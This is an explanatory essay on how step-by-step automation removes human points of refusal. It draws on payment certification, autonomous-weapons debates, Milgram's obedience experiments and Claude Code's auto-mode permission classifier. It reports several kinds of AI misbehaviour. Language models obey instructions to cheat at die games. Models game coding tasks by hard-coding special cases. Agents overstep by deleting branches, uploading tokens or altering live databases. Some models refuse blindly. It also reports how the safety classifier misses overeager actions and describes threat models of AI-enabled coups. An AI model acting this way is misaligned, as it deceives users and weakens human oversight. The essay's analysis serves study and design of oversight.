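# How step-by-step automation removes the points where a person can refuse

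## What a refusal point is and how one can disappear

Organisations that can do serious harm, such as armies and treasuries, have usually divided their most important actions among several people. One person proposes the action, others check it, and someone else carries it out. Any of them can hold it up. Automation rarely changes this arrangement all at once. A manager hands one step to a machine, and a few years later a successor hands over another, each for a sensible reason. Automation creep is this gradual transfer of tasks from people to machines through many separate decisions, none of which determines how much is automated overall. One of its effects is that people lose the points in a process where they could have said no.

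For example, suppose a government office is paying a contractor for generators. A receiving clerk counts the generators and signs for them. An accountable official matches the invoice to the contract and the clerk's receipt. A certifying officer declares the payment correct and lawful, and a disbursing officer releases the money. Some weeks later, a review official checks a sample of past payments. The example is simplified, but the US Department of Defense (DoD) does divide the work of making payments among officials with titles like these. DoD's *Certifying Officers, Departmental Accountable Officials, and Review Officials* (2022) says the work is divided because any single official would find it hard to control every aspect of a payment in person.

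Each of the five can do something different. The clerk can refuse to sign for generators that never arrived, though she may not know what they should cost. The accountable official can send back an inflated invoice without having seen a generator. The certifying officer can withhold the certificate and has a strong motive to be careful, because US law (*31 USC 3528*, as published by OpenJurist) makes that officer responsible for the facts, arithmetic and legality of the payment, and for repaying money that is paid out illegally. The disbursing officer can decline to release the funds. The review official can report a bad payment and help recover it, but cannot stop it, because the money has already gone.

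### Five conditions

A checkpoint is a step that formally waits for a human decision before the process continues. The office has four checkpoints, because no step waits for the review official. A refusal point is a checkpoint where the person deciding has the information, time, skill, authority and physical means to stop the action. A nominal checkpoint still formally waits for a decision but is no longer a refusal point.

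For the certifying officer the five conditions come to this:

- Information: she sees the contract and the receipt, and not just a total.
- Time: she has long enough to read them.
- Skill: she knows the rules well enough to recognise an illegal payment.
- Authority: her refusal holds, and her superior cannot punish her for it or send the voucher to a more obliging desk.
- Physical means: the money cannot move without her, because the computer has no other route to the bank.

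She needs all five. An officer is only a nominal checkpoint if she has every document but no power to refuse, or if she has full powers but only three seconds to decide.

People arguing about autonomous weapons have drawn up similar lists under the name "meaningful human control". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) sets out four, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank), the campaign group Article 36 and the Red Cross. All four want the operator to have adequate information. The robot arms committee explicitly asks for time to deliberate, the think tank asks for training, and everyone except the think tank asks for some way to intervene. None of them lists the operator's authority to refuse. Article 36 asks for accountability, but that settles who answers for an attack afterwards. The lack of authority to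 refuse matters in an army because a soldier with perfect information and an abort button may still be punished for pressing it.

The conditions can also fail without anyone deciding to remove anything. In August 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. DiNapoli recounts that steering control had passed by accident from the helm to a neighbouring station, on a touch-screen system that automatically offered control to other stations. The crew had full authority to turn the ship, but in the confusion they did not regain control in time. The Navy's investigation blamed the crew, while federal safety investigators found that the system's design had made the crew's errors more likely.

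### Catching mistakes and declining orders

A refusal point lets someone catch mistakes, as when the clerk notices that the contractor has billed for forty generators and delivered fourteen. It also lets someone decline an order that is wrong even though it was correctly given. Suppose a minister tells the same office to pay a militia that has been burning villages. The papers are complete, the sum is right and the law allows the payment. An error check would find nothing, so only an official who refuses to send the money can stop the payment.

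A machine may well be better than a person at catching mistakes, since software can compare every invoice with every receipt without tiring. But a program that tests orders against rules passes every order that meets them, so it may not do the job of refusing at all. Someone could program a refusal into it, but whoever can do that can usually remove it. Accuracy figures therefore settle only part of the argument over a checkpoint. An office that replaces its clerks with better software can show that errors fell, but it has no record of the orders the clerks would later have refused.

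Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, made the same separation in a military setting. It warned that dictators could use robots to crack down on their own people "without fear their troops would turn on ...". This is a form of the many-hands argument, which holds that large wrongful acts need many people's cooperation, so people can limit power by refusing. Supporters of such weapons reply that a robot does not shoot civilians out of fear or anger. That is a good point about soldiers who lose control of themselves, but it does not address a crackdown, where the robots would be doing what the ruler wanted.

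Legal writing on human oversight has mostly focused on errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that a person may play beside an algorithm, including correcting its errors, slowing the process down, taking responsibility for the result and keeping a job in human hands. None is plainly the role of declining a valid order. The nearest are probably the "friction" role and the "stand-in" role, in which a person represents human values.

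### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for this come from control engineering, and Human Rights Watch defined three of them for weapons. With a human in the loop, the robot can select targets and fire only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without any human input. The same terms apply to payments or medical alerts, where a person must approve each action, watches and can interrupt, or has no part in the individual action.

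Not all governments use these terms. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) matched them to those in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The directive uses "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for what campaigners call a weapon with a human on the loop. Its broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covers weapons with or without a human supervisor.

Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe where a person stands in a process, but not what the person can do there. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the military should drop these terms, partly because an operator asleep at the switch still counts as being in or on the loop. Human Rights Watch had already tried to address this in 2012 by classifying a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision was too limited to matter.

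DiNapoli's other complaint is that whether a human is in the loop depends on how broadly one defines the process. In a car with adaptive cruise control, which maintains the distance from the car in front, the driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if it is keeping the distance. An official who wants to report that a human is in the loop can often make the claim true by defining the process broadly enough.

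### The ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not, and that they never intended the scale as guidance for designers. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The revised levels are roughly as follows.

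| Level | What the computer does | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Action |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Action |
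| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Action |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Action |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | Action |

At level 5 the system acts only if the operator approves, while at level 6 it acts unless she vetoes. She may sit at the same screen with the same two buttons, but if she is ill, overloaded or undecided, the action now goes ahead instead of waiting. She has moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Strictly speaking, the checkpoint has gone because the process no longer waits for her decision, although a long veto period and an alert operator can come close to replacing it. Much therefore depends on the length of the period. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank described level 6 as informing the human "in plenty of time" to stop the action, but by 2000 the wording was "a restricted time to veto".

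Some commanders have asked for this step openly. In a Senate hearing in February 2020, which DiNapoli quotes, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of North American air defence, said the military had to move from a human in the loop to a "human on the loop". He wanted the change for speed, with machines doing what they could and people keeping the decisions that were ethically theirs.

The larger change in 2000 was that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave each of four stages of work its own level, instead of giving the whole system one number. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can therefore be at a modest level 5 for choosing an action and at a very high level for gathering information. Someone who looks only at the choice will see a human approving every action and miss how little of the evidence that human has handled.

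### Six ways to lose a refusal point

The office that buys generators could lose its certifying officer's refusal in any of these ways:

1. Deletion: the office abolishes certification, and invoices go straight to payment.
2. Merging of posts: one person now both certifies and disburses, so one consent does the work of two.
3. A default that proceeds: the money leaves on Friday unless she stops it.
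4. Too little time: she still approves every voucher, at four seconds each.
5. Upstream automation: software assembles the information or options on which she decides, and she cannot check them.
6. Rules set in advance: she approves a rule for a whole class of payments and never sees the single payments it releases.

Merging two roles can look like tidying up. Before a 1996 change in the law, DoD had no certifying officers, and only its disbursing officers were liable for bad payments. DoD's *Accountable Officials and Certifying Officers* (1998) then called for the new certifying officers to be independent of the disbursing officers and organisationally separate from them, "whenever practicable". A staff cut is enough to make separating the two roles impracticable.

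Time pressure and upstream automation are harder to spot because they leave the written procedure unchanged. The US Army's C-RAM gun system detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds at them. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator quoted by DiNapoli thought the job was reaching the limits of human reaction.

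DiNapoli's example of upstream automation is a set of three systems that the US military tested together in 2020. TITAN compiled data from many sources, Prometheus picked out threats and produced coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched weapons to them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover these systems because none of them is itself a weapon. A commander could keep the final decision and still be choosing from a list she had no means of checking. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output, makes her more likely to take the list as given.

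People disagree about whether advance rules count as a loss at all. C-RAM can also fire with no operator involved, and one lawyer whom DiNapoli cites argues that humans still make the targeting decision in that case, because engineers programmed their judgment into the gun. DiNapoli broadly agrees. He calls control meaningful if a human can "understand and shape" a system's outcomes. He does not require that a human be able to intervene, partly because many states already use defensive weapons that would fail that requirement. He says people can exert control as designers, operators or supervisors, and that less control in one role requires more in another. The Red Cross doubts that control at the design and deployment stages can make up for its absence when the weapon picks a target.

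Good engineers with a long test programme can catch many mistakes in advance, probably more than a tired operator would catch at night, but they cannot decline an order that nobody has yet given. When they wrote the code, they did not know who would command the weapon in ten years or whom it would face. The supervisor of a drone swarm has a similar problem with individual strikes. DiNapoli compares her to someone microwaving popcorn, who cannot control any single kernel but can stop the oven if the popcorn starts to burn. She can stop the swarm, but only after the first strike she would have refused.

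Removing a refusal point is sometimes justified. A mortar round lands within seconds, so a C-RAM that waited for careful deliberation would leave the people below unprotected. A clerk who copies figures from one form to another adds delay and typing errors. A person's power to refuse can also do harm, as when an official holds up lawful payments to people he dislikes. Crootof and colleagues also warn against adding a person to a process just because the algorithm has faults, since this tends to set up both the person and the system to fail.

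The concern is with removals whose combined effect nobody chose. For example, the office might bring in scanners to count deliveries because they are more accurate than the clerk, then buy software to match invoices, and later let a standing rule certify routine payments. After contractors complain about late money, it might give the disbursing officer two hours to object instead of requiring the officer's approval. Four managers might make these changes over a decade, each with good figures to support the decision. If the minister's order to pay the militia then arrives at night, correctly filled in and within the rule, the money could be gone by morning without the order reaching anyone who could decline it.

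## When people refuse, and what changes when a machine takes their place

Removing the officials who could have declined the militia payment only matters if at least one of them would have declined it. Most officials process whatever they are given, so those removed might well have approved the payment anyway. Since the early 1960s, psychologists have ordered volunteers to hurt people to find out how many refuse, and the proportion varies enormously with the set-up of the experiment.

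### Milgram's variations

Stanley Milgram ran the best-known of these experiments, mostly at Yale University, between August 1961 and May 1962. A volunteer thought he was joining a study of memory. As the "teacher", he tested a "learner" on pairs of words and pressed a switch to give an electric shock for every wrong answer. The thirty switches went up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and got no shocks, but the volunteer heard him protest, scream and finally fall silent. If the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on. In the standard version, 25 of 40 people continued to 450 volts.

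That result comes from one of 23 versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, assembled the counts for all of them. In the 21 versions where going to 450 volts meant obeying, 43.6% of 740 participants did so, which means that more than half refused at some point. The versions differed a great deal:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant reads the questions while another "teacher" gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
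| Two fellow teachers press the participant to obey | 29 of 40 |
| Standard version | 25 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the participant to continue alone | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 |

When Milgram's participants only read out the questions and someone else gave the shocks, all but three stayed to the end. Many people in an office or an army also prepare for an act that someone else carries out, such as the official who matches invoices before payment or the analyst who compiles a target list. If Milgram's result applies to them, they rarely refuse, and it would be a mistake to count each of them as a safeguard. A manager who hands the last step to a machine and keeps the staff who prepare the file may have kept the people least likely to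 object. This is an extrapolation, since Milgram's participants were helping another person, not a machine.

When two fellow teachers, both actors, refused to continue, 36 of 40 real participants also stopped before the end, even though the experimenter urged them to carry on. One person's refusal can encourage others to refuse, so when an official leaves, the process loses both her own possible refusal and the example that might have emboldened the person at the next desk. It is therefore a mistake to count the officials in a process as if each decided alone.

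Each of these two results comes from a single group of forty people. Haslam and colleagues pooled the 21 versions in a statistical model and found that both assisting indirectly and having rebellious peers affected the odds of obeying. But only one version tested each factor, so the pooling can't add much to the raw counts.

### Doubts about the experiments, and newer ones

The main criticism of Milgram is that many of his volunteers didn't believe the shocks were real. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed in the shocks gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts. Hollander and Turowetz (summarised by the British Psychological Society) listened to 91 interviews from just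 after the sessions and found that most participants doubted anyone had come to serious harm. Other researchers who went back to Milgram's data disagree, writing in Scientific American that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed in the shocks, and asking why people would get so upset about shocks they knew were fake.

If the critics are right, the experiments understate how often people refuse, because those who thought they were hurting someone tended to stop sooner. That makes human checkpoints look slightly more reliable, but an official far from the harm can also tell herself that it probably isn't real.

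Researchers also dispute why people obeyed, which matters more for anyone designing a checkpoint. One explanation is that they dreaded confronting the experimenter. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) cites an analysis that sorted the versions of Milgram's experiment by whether stopping required an open clash with the experimenter. On average, 55% of participants went to the end in versions that required a clash, compared with only 11% in those that didn't. On this account, many obedient people wanted to stop but could not bring themselves to say so.

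The recordings are at least compatible with that. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study by Kaposi and Sumeghy of 136 sessions. The fully obedient participants always pressed the switch, but none followed the whole procedure. In 48% of the rounds they skipped or spoiled another step, for instance by reading the next question over the learner's screams. The experimenter rarely corrected them. People who later quit had been more careful, breaking the rules in 31% of rounds before they stopped, but the tapes don't show why.

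Ethical rules now prevent researchers from running the full procedure, so Grzyb and Dolinski stopped their experiment in Poland at 150 volts, the tenth switch. Of 40 people, 36 reached that point, even though the researchers had told them at least three times that they could leave and keep their pay. In a second group, participants first taught the learner the material, which might have made them feel more responsible for him. In that group, 31 of 40 reached 150 volts, but the difference could be due to chance.

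Other recent experiments have produced both very low and very high rates of refusal. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers had disobeyed orders to give someone real shocks. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study of 53 military officer cadets, every cadet refused at least one order to send a shock. Around two thirds disobeyed for the victim's sake in at least a tenth of the trials, a slightly smaller share than among civilians, and six did so in more than 90% of the trials.

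There is no general rate of refusal to apply to a treasury or an army. People refuse more when the victim is close, when others are refusing, and probably when they can refuse without a confrontation. An organisation has some control over all of these conditions.

### The same instruction given to a person and a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared human and machine subordinates. They used a game in which a player sees ten rolls of a die and reports each one, earning the reported number in cents, so lying pays. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for an agent to do the reporting. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 human agents, whom they paid to comply, and to the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

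Both people and machines overwhelmingly obeyed instructions to be honest, but they differed when told to cheat as much as possible. Llama complied with 79% of these instructions and the other three models with 98%. In a second experiment, participants declared earnings instead of using the die, and a 35% tax on those earnings went to the Red Cross. The models complied with instructions to cheat about 60% of the time. Across the two experiments, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat, although refusing cost them money. The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, so differences in wording don't explain it.

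These people may have refused more readily than Milgram's volunteers because refusing cost them only a few cents and they did not have to defy a superior standing over them. The experiment is weak evidence of how many clerks would risk their jobs to refuse, but it does compare human and machine subordinates on equal terms, and the humans refused far more often.

Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the models refuse. They added a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a flat ban on misreporting die rolls. They put each one either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations. The other three mostly kept cheating in the die game unless the flat ban came at the end of the user's message. A ban that specific works only if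 someone has foreseen that form of cheating.

Delegating also made the people giving the orders less honest. In two further experiments with about 1,400 participants, 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Among people who delegated by writing explicit rules for a program, about 75% were. That fell to about half when people chose the data that would train the program, and to about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Someone who sets a dial never has to ask for a lie explicitly, but a human subordinate might have made her do so by asking what she wanted done.

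The vagueness of the interface seems to matter more here than whether the subordinate is a machine. When people had to write their instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for any cheating in the die game, and they did not clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from people. In the tax experiment, they asked for slightly more from machines.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with the models of 2026, which may behave differently. Newer evidence on other kinds of dishonesty is mixed. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions on coding tasks and counted how often they cheated, nearly always by writing a special case into the code. GPT-5.5 cheated in all of its 60 episodes and Claude Opus 4.8 in 70%. But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that the same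 two models almost never lied in most of the domains tested, even when they had a business incentive to lie. Nobody had told the models to cheat in either case, so these figures don't measure obedience to a dishonest order. They do suggest that a model's good conduct in one kind of work doesn't reliably predict its conduct in another.

### Power that needs many hands

Unlike a die game, which tests one subordinate at a time, the many-hands argument concerns thousands of them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make it in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a state. They argue that even a dictator has to keep enough soldiers, officials and workers on his side. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that need, and someone could build those systems to be loyal to a single person.

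The paper considers AI that outperforms the best human experts and can control robots in place of soldiers, which was far beyond what existed when it was written. It argues that a coup wouldn't require automating the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. In one scenario, a military buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival. The head of state wants them to obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. This could make a coup possible even if nobody, except perhaps the head of state, wanted that.

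Refusals have sometimes changed the outcome. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz took Berlin with a paramilitary brigade and proclaimed a new German government. Senior civil servants would not work for it, and the Reichsbank, the central bank, would not release money on Kapp's authority. Together with a general strike, these refusals ended the putsch within days. The strike probably contributed most to its collapse, but a government without officials or cash could not do much anyway. Refusal had also helped the putschists. When the elected government asked the army for protection, most senior commanders would not fire on them.

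Refusals can matter even when they fail to stop the act. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, refused too, and the next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed Cox. But the two departures had made the order a public scandal. Within days Nixon agreed to hand over tapes he had been withholding, and by early November there was a new special prosecutor. If a program had carried out the dismissal at the first request, there would have been no resignations to draw public attention to it.

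In many other cases, people carried out their orders. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and in each one, enough people took part. The need for cooperation is therefore an imperfect check, but it reliably forces a plotter to recruit, and each person he approaches may expose him. The check also depends on what people expect of each other. According to Forethought, soldiers in established democracies stay loyal partly because they expect other soldiers to, and coups often succeed by looking inevitable. This fits Milgram's finding that most participants refused to continue after seeing two others refuse.

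### Training a machine to refuse

If machines take over the work of soldiers and officials, their developers could try to train them to refuse as a decent soldier would. In January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith set this goal for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in *Claude's Constitution*. They argue that seizing power illegitimately has traditionally required many hands, and they ask Claude to think of itself as one of them and refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

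The request has limits. The document covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. Claude may decline to take part, but Askell and Carlsmith also ask it not to undermine the ability of people with proper authority to stop or correct it, so it is closer to a soldier who won't fire than to one who mutinies. They also say that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may fall short of their description.

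Forethought similarly wants military AI to follow the law, and sometimes to refuse an order even when a commander insists it is legal. But in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law is, and a leader could use AI to draft a legal justification that the machines would accept. Forethought also expects people to be reluctant to trust a weapon to judge whether an order is legal.

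Copies of one model also tend to behave alike. A battalion contains several hundred people with different consciences, and a plotter can't be sure of all of them. If the soldiers were copies of one model, a false story that fooled one would probably fool the rest. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) offers some evidence from a milder setting, in which AI agents could cheat on tasks while working beside silent, honest or cheating colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 180 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in all 180 of its runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro was less uniform, cheating in 45% of runs beside an honest colleague and 98% beside a cheating one, much as Milgram's volunteers followed their peers. Forethought suggests buying military AI from several independent developers, so that a plotter would at least have to win over more than one kind of machine.

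The owner can also retrain the model. According to *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, and it cheated in 80% of the coding episodes. Sonnet 5.5, released in September, cheated in none. This improvement shows how much a model's conduct can change between versions, and an owner who wanted a less scrupulous model could train for the opposite change. Nixon had to go through two officials, in public view, before he found one who would obey, whereas a ruler who controls a model's training might make a whole workforce obedient with one update.

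He would still need engineers to make the update, and they could refuse. In that sense, a trained refusal moves the refusal point from the soldiers to the people who train their replacements. There are far fewer of those people, and Forethought warns that AI may take over their work too. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but thinks some would be hard for a leader to remove alone, such as terms of service that an AI company enforces against a government.

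Models can also refuse mistakenly. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes language models that refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The many-hands argument relies on nearly the opposite behavior, because such a model would favor whoever wrote the rules. It would turn away the villager trying to get round the militia's curfew, and might well process the militia's payment because the paperwork is in order. Refusing too much also has drawbacks, as Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge, and an army would not keep a system that often declined lawful orders.

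A buyer also can't rely on asking the model what it would do, because a stated intention to refuse is weak evidence until someone has tested it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared models' stated willingness to take shortcuts with how often they cheated on impossible coding tasks, and found only a weak relation. The comparison covered just five models and used different tasks for the two measures, so it is far from conclusive.

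The case for trained refusal is still stronger than it seems from these objections, because the human alternative is often a frightened subordinate. Many of Milgram's volunteers seem to have continued because they couldn't face being rude to a man in a laboratory coat. Another explanation is that each shock was only slightly stronger than the last, so there was never an obvious place to stop. A model has no pension to lose, and its developers can train it to resist this kind of pressure. Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude's absolute prohibitions, which include one on helping with the most flagrant seizures of power, should hold against "incremental pressure". Two peers could reduce the number of Milgram's volunteers who obeyed from 29 in 40 to 4 in 40, but Claude Opus 5.5 behaved the same way whatever its colleagues did.

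GPT-5.6 Sol was just as consistent, however, and it cheated every time. Consistency is only worth having if the model does the right thing, and its owner has a large say in that. A trained refusal is therefore much more attractive as an addition to a human one than as a replacement. A treasury that had such a model check payments before its certifying officer did would have two quite different chances to stop the payment to the militia. If the model replaced her, the treasury would have only one chance, and the minister might be able to have the model retrained.

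## Why each removal looks justified: approval steps in AI coding tools

A treasury that keeps both the certifying officer and the model has to pay for both, and eventually someone responsible for the budget will ask what the officer adds. She makes mistakes, delays payments, draws a salary and is tired by the two-hundredth voucher. If she works in another city, a broken connection stops everything. These are the usual reasons for taking a person out of a process, and they are often good ones.

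Software engineers sometimes write these reasons down. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (Sousa and Correia, 2026) catalogues common designs for the automated sequences that test and release software. A sequence that developers start by hand depends on someone remembering and being available, so in one design an event, such as a new code change, starts it. Nobody can then decide that a particular change doesn't need the sequence, a drawback that the catalogue lists but that matters very little for a routine test.

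### The local argument

The argument for removing a human step usually goes like this:

1. The person at this step now stops a certain share of the bad cases.
2. A machine would stop a larger share, faster and more cheaply.
3. So the machine should take over the step.

This argument is local because it considers one step and assumes that everything around it stays the same. It compares the machine with the reviewer's current performance, which the employer has largely determined. Suppose the certifying officer gets 300 vouchers a day and stops one in seven of the bad ones. Software that stops six in seven is clearly better. But nobody has found out what she would stop if she got only the thirty largest vouchers and had time to read them. An organisation can overload a checkpoint, measure the result, and then argue honestly for removing it.

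The comparison also covers only mistakes, so it leaves out orders like the minister's to pay the militia.

### How Claude Code stopped asking

In 2026, Anthropic documented one such removal in detail. Its programming agent, Claude Code, takes instructions in ordinary language, then edits files and runs commands on the developer's computer. By default, it originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement from March, describes this default as safe but says it kept developers from starting a large task and walking away.

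The approval prompts guarded against real accidents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives three examples from the company's internal log. One agent deleted remote branches of code after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the model took more initiative than the user wanted while trying to help.

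But users approved nearly everything. The approval rate was 93% in the March article and 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. Most commands are harmless, and if one in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing permission for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Experienced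 users also interrupted the agent more often, according to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so they had moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed ("on the loop"). Many users had therefore weakened the checkpoint, one setting at a time, before Anthropic changed the default.

Auto mode leaves approvals to a classifier, a second AI model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. Reading files and editing them within the project needs no review. For riskier actions, such as most shell commands, the classifier first makes a quick judgment that errs towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it has flagged. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job.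 After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user. If there is no user to ask, the process stops, which is a more cautious answer to the problem of the unreliable link than letting the machine carry on alone.

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March as an option for some customers. On 14 August it became the default on several plans, as Hall (2026) also reported in *PSA*. On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes it as the starting mode for terminal sessions in newer versions of Claude Code on every plan. Users can still switch back to approving actions, but in less than a year the default moved from level 5 on the ten-level scale, where the computer acts if the human approves, to roughly level 7,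 where it acts and then informs the human.

### What 1,053 testers let through

Before changing the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm.

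The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% early on and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The other two figures in this table follow by subtraction:

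| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone would have stopped 937 commands, and adding the testers would have raised that to 943. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if their successes had been unrelated to the classifier's. If a treasury puts a model in front of its certifying officer and she reviews vouchers the way these testers reviewed prompts, she will add almost nothing to what the model catches, so the treasury can't assume she is a useful second check.

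The testers had little at stake, and a developer whose own company's database is at risk might check more carefully. Anthropic therefore also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This result points in the same direction as the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

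These results are strong evidence that the old check was failing to catch mistakes. Auto mode adds a check for users who had turned the prompts off. It also suspends the broadest standing permissions, so the classifier reviews commands those permissions used to let through. Inside Anthropic, it stopped an agent from shutting down processes across about two thousand units of running software and deleting training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.

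Auto mode compares less favourably with a careful reviewer. In March, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. By August, after work with the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on a set of artificial attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%. But Anthropic was now asking whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", and a new default applies to careful reviewers as well.

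### An order the user should not have given

The person who approves Claude Code's commands is usually the person who asked for the work. Her approval protects her and any systems she can reach from the agent's mistakes, but it never did much to protect other people from her.

The tests reflect this, since testers had a chance to catch an error but were never given a wrongful order that they could refuse. In its analysis of real sessions, Anthropic deliberately separated harm the user had asked for from harm the user hadn't, and compared the two approval methods only on the second kind. That is a sensible way to compare them, but it doesn't show how either would handle a wrongful instruction.

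The classifier would usually follow the instruction, since it mainly checks whether the user authorised the action. But Anthropic designed it never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. The model doing the work may also refuse because of its training.

Losing the chance to refuse at each approval prompt matters little for a developer working on her own project, but it could matter more for an employee acting on someone else's orders. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to erase records that a court has asked for. With manual approval, she has to agree to the deletions as they come up, perhaps thirty times, and she might stop at any of them. In auto mode, she may only have to give one instruction, so she can still refuse, but only once. Nobody seems to have tested whether thirty prompts would give her thirty chances to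 reconsider or simply wear her down.

### Fewer prompts, in better places

Claude Code can also show the user a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of the prompts to approve single actions. Evidently, the same people who approve almost every command will object when the agent explains what it intends to do.

This suggests asking a person for only a handful of approvals, at the moments when a mistake would be serious. Anthropic's experiment didn't test that option. It compared a person who sees a long series of prompts with a classifier that replaces her. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the software site martinfowler.com, argues more generally that the system around a coding agent needn't eliminate human input, and should direct it to where it is most important.

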